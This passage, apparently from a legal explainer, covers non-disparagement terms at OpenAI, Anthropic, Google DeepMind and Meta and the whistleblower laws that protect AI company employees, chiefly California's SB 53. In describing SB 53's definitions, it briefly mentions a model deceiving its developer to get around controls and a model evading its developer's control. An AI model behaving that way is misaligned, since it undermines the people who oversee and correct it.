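Within a week of the first Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit documents and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as NBC Los Angeles reported. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

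Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the equity provision and said he hadn't known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents containing such provisions carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. The signatures make it harder to blame the legal department alone for the terms, though they don't prove that Altman had read the provisions.

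Some of the release emails said that OpenAI was releasing the recipient from any non-disparagement provision. Others said only that the company "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", according to comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. One recipient pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, which left the legal effect of an email unclear.

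OpenAI released another former employee from the non-disparagement term but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. This person could now criticise OpenAI but apparently could not tell anyone about the earlier restriction. They asked for permission to do so, and OpenAI gave it. Others may have stayed quiet because of the same promise, without asking for permission.

### Anthropic's severance terms

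The news about OpenAI led people to ask about its competitors. In the summer of 2024, an Anthropic co-founder said publicly that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had decided that these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June.

Anthropic said it had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. If that is right, its employees were in a much better position than OpenAI's, because someone who refused to sign gave up a severance payment rather than equity they had already earned. Companies also tend to offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off, so many who resigned would never have seen the terms.

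The two companies were more alike on secrecy. Anthropic's co-founder said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". A former employee replied that their agreement had been perfectly clear and had explicitly prohibited any mention of it. Anthropic then said it did not deny having offered confidential agreements and was only confirming that people could now talk about them.

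Anthropic also promised not to enforce old terms against people who raised safety concerns. The promise did not cover former employees who wanted to criticise its business conduct or treatment of staff, though such criticism is not always easy to separate from safety concerns. For example, someone who says that managers ignored a colleague's warning is criticising both the company's safety work and its management. The former employee who had disputed the word "unclear" asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the term on other subjects, and later reported that the company had released them from it entirely. Other former employees could not tell from this whether Anthropic would release them too.

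The broader promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed a few months later.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's terms became public more than two years after OpenAI's. Liguori, who had worked there for three years, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing cooperation with the US and Israeli militaries, according to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*. She criticised Google in the interview, published on 21 October 2026, even though she said that in principle she could not do so for the rest of her life.

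On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month over Google's military work, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures. He said he had formally raised the problem with the company in September and that nothing had changed.

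Current employees in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised the clause and others posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Two employees spoke anonymously to The Washington Post. One said the public often learns about potential harms only when insiders speak out, according to NDTV.

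In response, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, and that their non-disparagement clauses no longer applied after they left.

The protesting employees wanted their existing contracts changed, and neither step did that. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that saying you won't use a clause is different from deleting it. Executives leave and companies change their minds. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, English courts can sometimes hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract, if someone has relied on it and breaking it would be unfair. A former DeepMind researcher would have a good argument under this doctrine. But the company may be able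 to withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, so a researcher who wants to speak freely in ten years would be safer with an amended contract.

Google's changes also do little for current employees. The executive's assurance was about people who leave, and new hires are still bound while employed. A DeepMind researcher in London who publicly criticises a Google launch could therefore breach their contract under the old or the new terms.

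### Limits in US law

No federal law bans non-disparagement terms in general. Several laws, including the SEC's Rule 21F-17, stop companies from using them in particular situations, but often none of these laws covers a warning about a dangerous AI model.

The broadest limit comes from the National Labor Relations Board. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered severance agreements to eleven employees it was permanently laying off. The agreements barred them from making statements to the hospital's employees or the public that could harm its image, and from revealing the agreement's terms. The Board held that the hospital broke the law merely by offering these agreements, because employees could get the money only by giving up rights under Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA). It noted that the ban on criticism had no time limit and covered much more than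 the employees' own dealings with the hospital.

The National Labor Relations Board's decision in *McLaren Macomb* overturned two 2020 decisions that usually let an employer offer non-disparagement terms if it had done nothing else to coerce the employees. A federal appeals court upheld the result against the hospital in 2024 without deciding whether the Board was right to abandon its earlier approach. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew a memo that had interpreted *McLaren Macomb* broadly. The decision still appears to be the law in December 2026, but the Board's new majority could easily return to the 2020 rule.

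*McLaren Macomb* generally doesn't cover supervisors, so it may not help a team lead negotiating an exit. It also rests on Section 7, which seldom covers a warning about danger to the public. A researcher could still use it to challenge a broad term, because the Board looks at what the wording forbids, not only at what the researcher plans to say. If the term would stop people from complaining about pay or staffing, it may be unlawful even though the researcher wants to talk about biological weapons. The researcher would normally have six months to file a charge.

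The narrower federal Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents courts from enforcing non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms in disputes over sexual harassment or sexual assault if the employee agreed to the terms before the dispute arose. It would not have helped Kokotajlo, whose concerns were about OpenAI's technology.

In California, a separation agreement that restricts what an employee may say about workplace conditions must include an exception for discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. The employer must also tell the employee that they have the right to consult a lawyer, and allow at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have included five business days, so the legal minimum gives little protection to someone deciding whether to risk millions of dollars.

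### Section 43J in Britain

British law deals with the problem more directly. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. This applies to settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, even if they don't mention it. Kirsch's clause therefore doesn't remove any whistleblower's rights by leaving out the exemption, although someone who reads only the contract won't know that.

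Because of the words "in so far as", the section removes the part of the clause that blocks a protected disclosure and leaves the rest in place. A disclosure qualifies only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Disclosures to the public must meet further conditions.

If a DeepMind researcher tells the appropriate regulator that a system is putting people's safety at risk, Google could not use the clause against the disclosure, provided it met the legal test. If the researcher instead posts that Google should not work with armies because war is wrong, the clause would remain in force under section 43J, because the post expresses a moral opinion and probably contains no qualifying information. Liguori's public objections, as reported, were partly moral opinions of this kind, so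 she could not count on section 43J to protect everything she said, though a court might still refuse to enforce a lifetime ban for other reasons.

### How Meta enforced its term

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement term when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused the company's leaders of serious misconduct. The company, since renamed Meta, took her to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case.

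The day after Wynn-Williams's book was published, an emergency arbitrator ruled for Meta. The arbitrator found that Meta would probably be able to show she had broken her promise not to disparage the company, and ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging statements. Meta said the book was false and defamatory, but it did not have to prove that to get the order, because her promise covered true criticism too. The order did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book. Wynn-Williams testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025.

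Wynn-Williams's agreement set damages of $50,000 for each material breach, so twenty interviews could cost her $1 million if an arbitrator counted each one as a separate breach. The British politician Louise Haigh told Parliament in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy. Meta said at the time that she had not had to pay anything under the agreement.

Meta's success shows that companies can sometimes enforce these terms, even against someone with a publisher and lawyers. A company might still hesitate to try, because the case drew attention to the book, which became a bestseller. An AI company that tried to silence a former safety researcher would risk drawing similar attention to the criticism, and would look as if it had something to hide.

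### Do terms deter people if nobody can enforce them?

Employers have ordinary reasons for wanting non-disparagement terms. They offer severance pay partly to end a bad working relationship quietly. A dismissed employee can tell their side of the story in public, while the company may be unable to answer without revealing private information about colleagues or creating new legal trouble. Spider's Web notes that former employees may also misjudge a risk, lack the wider business context or disagree with a lawful decision. Mutual terms can protect employees too, especially those worried about what a former manager will tell their next employer.

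These reasons support a short, limited term better than a lifetime ban. Defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, and confidentiality agreements cover secrets. A non-disparagement term mostly adds control over true statements and honest opinions about public facts, which are what the public has the most to gain from hearing from an expert.

One of the anonymous DeepMind employees doubted that the lifetime clause was enforceable, and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Research on non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining a competitor, supports the idea that unenforceable promises change behaviour. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020) that employees with these clauses were less likely to move to competitors, even in states whose courts would not enforce them. Criticising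 an old employer is different from taking a new job, but in both cases people have to guess what a court would do, and a wrong guess could be expensive.

A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a more mixed account in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. They had signed the exit agreement but said fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They had assumed the non-disparagement term did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, because a lawsuit over that would be absurd. But they thought the agreement had probably had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping promises so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information.

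The same commenter thought other pressures did more to discourage criticism. Confidentiality agreements ruled out criticism based on what people had seen inside a company. Companies could also become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners.

This is one person's account, and people who stayed silent because they feared the term would be less likely to write about it. But the account suggests that removing non-disparagement terms would free fewer people to speak than campaigners hope. Removing them is still worthwhile, because it has little downside for a company and rules out one explanation for its former employees' silence.

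At all three AI companies, the terms changed or became public because of journalists, former employees and online arguments rather than a court ruling. Sayidali and colleagues write that in Kokotajlo's case, OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, while the law offered little protection. An employee whose employer attracts less attention may not have the same pressure on their side.

### When evaluators and officials have signed

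People who leave AI companies often go on to test AI models or advise governments. If they have promised never to criticise a company, others may reasonably question their judgement of it.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former OpenAI staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed the exit agreement. At the time, only five had publicly reported being released from it. The list included people who then held senior positions at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The post did not show that any particular official had signed, and its writers removed several names after people reported that they had not.

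One commenter thought the danger was exaggerated, because evaluators and officials already avoid attacking companies in public to appear impartial. The commenter would have been surprised if any of them had felt constrained in their official work. Several of the jobs also required them to give up their equity in AI companies. The commenter later accepted that the agreements were highly inappropriate, and that they did more damage when the signer was prominent and credible.

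The secrecy is probably worse than the promise. An agency that knows about an official's promise can give the OpenAI file to someone else, but it can't do that if the official isn't allowed to mention the promise. The post suggested that former employees who were free to speak should say so publicly, so that the others' silence would be more noticeable. It borrowed the idea from "warrant canaries", in which internet companies state that they have received no secret government demands for data and remove the statement if they receive one. Because this method depends on people volunteering the information, a government agency or evaluator could get a more reliable answer by asking every candidate before hiring and turning down anyone who cannot obtain a release from a secret term.

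### Posts A, B and C under a non-disparagement term

The hypothetical researcher signed a confidentiality agreement on joining. Kirsch found a lifetime ban on criticism in one such agreement, so the researcher should read the whole document before assuming it covers only secrets.

If the researcher's employment contract has no non-disparagement term, the company will probably ask for one when the researcher leaves and it offers severance. The researcher might then sign a term like OpenAI's old one and publish the three posts afterwards.

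Post A, the opinion that companies are developing AI too fast, is the least likely to breach the non-disparagement term, because it criticises an industry and the term protects one company and the people connected with it. The risk rises if the researcher adds "including the one I just left", or if the company is so dominant that readers will assume it is the target.

The term forbids Post B because it criticises the company's launch, and linking every fact to a public source would be no defence. The researcher could argue that the term is unlawfully broad under *McLaren Macomb*, or that California law protects the post because the launch involved an unlawful act in the workplace. Neither argument is certain to work. It would be much easier to ask, before signing, for an exception for public statements about safety, and to turn down the money if the company refuses.

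Post C, the unpublished test result, would already breach the confidentiality agreement. The non-disparagement term gives the company a second claim and possibly a second set of damages. If the company or a journalist later publishes the result, it is no longer secret, and the confidentiality agreement may no longer stop the researcher from discussing it. The non-disparagement term still would, so the person best able to explain the result to the public could be barred from doing so while most other people are free to discuss it.

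## Which warnings do US whistleblower statutes protect, and who must receive them?

A whistleblower statute can override a confidentiality agreement or non-disparagement term, but only for the reports it covers. Generally, an employee must report a kind of problem the statute lists, have reasonable grounds for believing it exists, and report it to a recipient the statute lists. The laws that matter most to AI company employees list managers and officials as recipients, so they usually don't protect an employee who gives the same information to a journalist.

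| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who deal with critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues |
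| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Suspected violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Supervisors and public bodies |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress and supervisors |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who have gone to the SEC | Suspected violations of securities law | The SEC |
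| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Employees and contractors, current or former | AI-related violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with serious dangers | Federal officials, Congress and managers |

### California's law on reporting violations

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, bars employers from retaliating against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute or regulation. Employees are protected even if reporting problems is part of their job, as it is for model evaluators. An employer also may not fire someone because it thinks they are about to report.

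In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report counts as a protected disclosure even if the recipient already knows about the problem. An evaluator who complains about an illegally omitted test therefore has as much protection as colleagues who complained about it earlier.

The section doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. The federal immunity in 18 USC 1833(b) may protect that employee from a trade secrets lawsuit, but it doesn't stop the company from firing them. An employee who reports that managers skipped a required test would be safer describing what happened without attaching the model's design.

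A more serious limitation for AI employees is that they must suspect a violation of law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked experts to advise on what should replace it. The experts pointed out that a company could break its own safety policy when releasing a model without breaking any law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. They suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports about a broader range of activities.

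### Two groups of employees under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) followed that suggestion in two ways. It made some company safety promises legally binding, and any employee can report a company that breaks them. It also let a smaller group, called covered employees, report certain dangers even if the company has broken no law. These protections took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*.

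The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026, the legal think tank LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. The list has very probably grown since, as companies have trained bigger models.

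Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because these are legal duties, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a suspected breach, including those who don't work on safety.

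Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

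LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition of a covered employee could be read broadly or narrowly. Anyone working on information security arguably helps prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could include much of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only the people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading applies.

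If an accountant at a large frontier developer learns that managers skipped a safety review required by the company's published framework, the accountant can report it under section 1102.5 because it may breach SB 53. If the accountant instead learns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the company has followed every rule, neither section is likely to protect the report. A model evaluator who reported the same danger would probably be protected.

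Neither group includes contractors. An earlier version of SB 53 covered them, but legislators removed them while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly committee's analysis noted that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses) would therefore have no protection under the bill. LawAI thinks long-term contractors who work full-time for one company could argue that they are really employees.

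### When a risk counts as catastrophic

A covered employee who reports a lawful activity must have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

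The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 excludes dangers from information already available in a similar form from other sources and from lawful activity by the federal government. An employee worried about a lawful military use of a model would therefore struggle to use this part of the law. But the whistleblower chapter covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), including those below the computing threshold, so a covered employee can report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

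LawAI objects that these requirements are too strict and too hard to apply. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate accidents could fall outside the definition because no single incident would be large enough. LawAI also reads the law as excluding cyberattacks that a human directs, regardless of the damage. Employees have to judge all this before reporting, when nobody can reliably say whether the harm would affect 40 people or 400.

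Bullock and Arnold imagine a company releasing a model that can carry out devastating cyberattacks. If users could give the model a target and leave it to work, an evaluator could argue that it acts without meaningful oversight. The company might reply that any attack would be the user's, because the user chose the target. The evaluator would have a stronger case if they reported that the company had publicly misdescribed its test results, which SB 53 makes illegal in some circumstances.

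### Who can receive a report, and what they can do

Under California's AI law, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not specifying whether "Attorney General" refers to the state or the US Attorney General, or whether a member of Congress is a federal authority.

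The uncertainty about the Attorney General shouldn't matter much. The term more naturally means California's Attorney General, because SB 53 allows covered employees to use a hotline run by that office, and the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. The uncertainty about Congress is more serious, because an employee could reasonably assume that a senator is a safe person to tell, then learn during a lawsuit that a judge disagrees.

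The list also leaves out most state agencies. The Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public, but it isn't a listed recipient for catastrophic-risk warnings. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells that office about a suspected violation, because it covers reports to any government agency. An employee warning about a danger that breaks no law would need to go to the Attorney General instead.

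The Attorney General's hotline passes reports to the appropriate authority. Officials handling a report must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Covered employees' reports under SB 53 are also exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may share these reports with the governor, legislators, state agencies or the federal government, but must first seriously consider trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information from these disclosures.

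These rules protect employees and sensitive information, but the public may never learn about a given warning. LawAI also doubts that officials could do much about some warnings, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An employee could therefore follow the procedure and the company could still release the model they warned about.

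### The company's anonymous channel

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken, a firmer timetable than OpenAI's policy sets for safety concerns. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

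Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a problem, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. Employees with only a vague suspicion can improve their position by recording what they saw and why it worried them.

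The employee can go to the Attorney General without trying the internal channel first, which is useful when a launch is a few days away or when senior managers already know about the danger and have accepted it.

### Contracts and remedies

Section 1102.5 forbids rules and policies that stop employees from reporting violations. SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The developer therefore can't use a confidentiality agreement to block a protected report to the Attorney General, but the agreement still applies to disclosures to journalists, competitors and the public.

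SB 53's whistleblower section has no trade secret exception like the one in section 1102.5, so covered employees have a better argument for including technical details that officials need to understand a danger. They should still give those details only to a listed recipient and leave out anything irrelevant.

Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice or by sending one each year and getting employees to acknowledge it. An employee who has never seen a notice may want to ask whether the company considers them covered. The answer would not bind a court, but it would be useful to know before reporting a danger.

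Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if they win, the court can order the company to pay their legal fees. The employee can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, perhaps to return to work. In deciding whether to grant one, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order. The law also makes it harder for a company to defend a dismissal by giving another reason for it.

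Under section 1102.5, an employer may have to pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. LawAI contrasts this with the maximum penalty of $1 million for a large developer's breaches of SB 53's transparency rules. A lawsuit would be a greater concern for the company, because the employee could claim lost pay and other damages, and the company would have to explain its conduct in court.

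Section 1102.5 also bars an employer from retaliating against an employee because a relative reported a violation. SB 53's section on catastrophic risks has no similar rule. LawAI considers this a weakness because in many San Francisco Bay Area couples both partners work in AI.

### Reporting that the official position is false

SB 53 gives employees a way to challenge their company's official position without speaking publicly. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its frontier models or about how it manages those risks. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

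Suppose a large developer announces that it has completed every test in its framework, but an evaluator knows that managers cancelled two of them. The evaluator can report the statement to the Attorney General, and so can an engineer on another team, because section 1102.5 covers any employee who reports a suspected violation. Each needs reasonable cause to believe the statement was illegal, but not proof. LawAI says this is the first time employees have had protection for correcting companies' statements about their safety frameworks, although only corrections made to authorities are protected.

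Official statements that are partly opinion, such as "our safeguards are among the strongest in the industry," would be more difficult to challenge than factual claims such as "we completed all the tests." The company might also show that the executive who made a false statement had relied on someone else's honest mistake. All frontier developers must avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

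An evaluator who posts "our announcement was false, and these are my own views" has no protection under this part of SB 53. The disclaimer makes clear that the company hasn't changed its position, but the post is addressed to the public, and SB 53 protects the correction only if the evaluator takes it to a listed recipient.

The disclaimer might matter more to the company if an employee's post is falsely reassuring. Suppose the head of safety writes from a personal account that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon. If that is untrue, the Attorney General might argue that the company was speaking through its head of safety. The company could cite the disclaimer in its defence, but that would be less convincing if the company had requested or promoted the post.

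### New York and Illinois

New York protects a wider range of people and warnings. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a suspected violation of law or a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They don't have to work in safety or predict more than 50 casualties. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough.

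Section 740 covers reports to supervisors and public bodies, which include legislators, courts, regulators and the police. It doesn't list the press. Before going to a public body, employees must generally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if, for example, there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, or they reasonably believe a supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and won't act. An employee who wins may get their job back, lost pay, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully, maliciously or wantonly.

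New York also has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It appears to have no whistleblower section of its own, but section 740 provides much of the protection that such a section would. Once the RAISE Act's duties apply, employees will be able to report failures to meet them as violations of law.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Separately, the state's general Whistleblower Act has, since January 2025, protected employees who in good faith tell a supervisor or government agency about a substantial and specific danger to the public. An ordinary engineer in New York or Illinois may therefore have more protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law than one in California, despite California's better-known AI whistleblower law.

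### Federal fraud laws and leaks to the press

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, several other kinds of fraud, or violations of SEC rules. An employee of a publicly traded AI company could use it if the company misled investors about a dangerous model, but the danger alone would not be enough.

Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, two auditors at the aircraft maker Boeing, were concerned about how the company checked the computer controls behind its financial reports. They gave information to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Boeing fired them for breaking its rules on contact with the media. They sought protection under the Act, arguing that a newspaper story could bring the problem to the attention of Congress or a federal agency, both of which are permitted recipients.

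In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that a leak to the press is protected because an official might read about it. Congress had listed who must receive a disclosure for it to be protected, and the press was not on the list. If such leaks counted, almost any public statement would be protected and the list would serve little purpose. Courts would probably rule similarly under other laws that list recipients if an AI researcher posted a warning in the hope that a regulator would see it.

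The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers better remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley, including double back pay and the right to go straight to federal court, but it protects only employees who report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data centre company Digital Realty, lost his job after reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not meet Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower and so could not use its retaliation protection. Sarbanes-Oxley does cover internal reports, but employees must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, and Somers had not done so.

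Employees may therefore have less protection under Dodd-Frank if they first give their company a chance to fix a problem. A researcher who believes that an AI company has misled investors should consider reporting to the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time.

The law sometimes protects federal employees who take their warnings to the press. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers "any disclosure" of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, unless a statute specifically prohibits it or the information is secret for national security reasons. In 2003, Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions during a hijacking alert. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that no statute had prohibited the disclosure, so the Act could protect it. The Act could in principle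 also protect a government employee who tests AI models, but not an employee of the company that built them.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Six U.S. senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would apply to almost any business that paid them for their work, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. An outside red-teamer whom SB 53 does not protect would therefore have a federal claim.

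They could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. They could also report an "AI violation", meaning either any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

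Under the second meaning, an employee would not have to identify a broken law or predict a number of deaths. A danger could count if it threatened 20 people or developed through many small incidents. But the employee would need to reasonably believe that someone had failed to deal with it properly. If a company found a serious danger and immediately stopped work on the model, an employee could not easily call the danger alone a violation. The words "substantial and specific" would also exclude a general complaint that AI is moving too fast, even one sent to the right official.

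The bill would protect reports to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. Covering Congress would remove the uncertainty under SB 53 about whether an employee who tells a senator is protected. The bill would also protect reports to a supervisor or to someone at the company whom the employee reasonably believes can deal with the problem, but not public posts or interviews.

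Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The employee would have up to six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from learning the important facts. But the bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation safety law with a 90-day deadline, so employees would probably have to complain to the department within 90 days to keep their claim.

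An employee who won a case under the bill would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. The SEC gives some tipsters a share of the resulting fine, but the bill doesn't.

No contract or company policy could take these rights away, including an agreement that forces employees into arbitration before they seek relief under the Act. Many companies prefer arbitration because it is private. California has little power to forbid it because federal law generally protects arbitration agreements, but Congress can make an exception to its own law. A right to a public trial could be as important as the money to an employee who wants the public to learn what happened.

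### Congress in late 2026

The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley, its lead sponsor, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill appears not to have become law since, despite organised support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in favour of the bill.

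Congress is also considering broader AI legislation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which they later split up. In July, the House Science Committee approved 11 bills containing most of the package. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which falls to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the pieces could be recombined for a House vote in December.

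The June draft would also override, or preempt, some state laws for three years. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes these as laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

Whether this would remove SB 53's whistleblower protections depends on the final wording. A company could argue that the protections are part of a law about frontier developers and should be preempted with the rest of it. An employee could reply that a ban on retaliation regulates how a company treats its staff, not how it builds models. SB 53 doesn't settle the question, because it provides only that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

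Section 1102.5 is more likely to survive than SB 53's protection because it covers every industry. If Congress replaced SB 53's safety duties with federal ones, section 1102.5 could still protect California employees who reported breaches of the new duties, because it also covers violations of federal statutes. Employees covered by SB 53 who report dangers that break no law would have the most to lose. If Congress removed SB 53's protection without passing something like Grassley's bill, they could be left with only the protection they had before 2026.

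As written, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government body. A researcher on a military project should therefore ask a lawyer whether the Attorney General is a safe recipient for a warning.

### Should the law protect going public?

Business groups opposed even SB 53's limited protection for employees who warn of dangers that break no law. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the state's existing law was strong and set a clear standard because it tied protection to violations of law. They thought the bill's phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, especially in research, where experts may disagree about what is risky. They also objected to a special rule for one industry.

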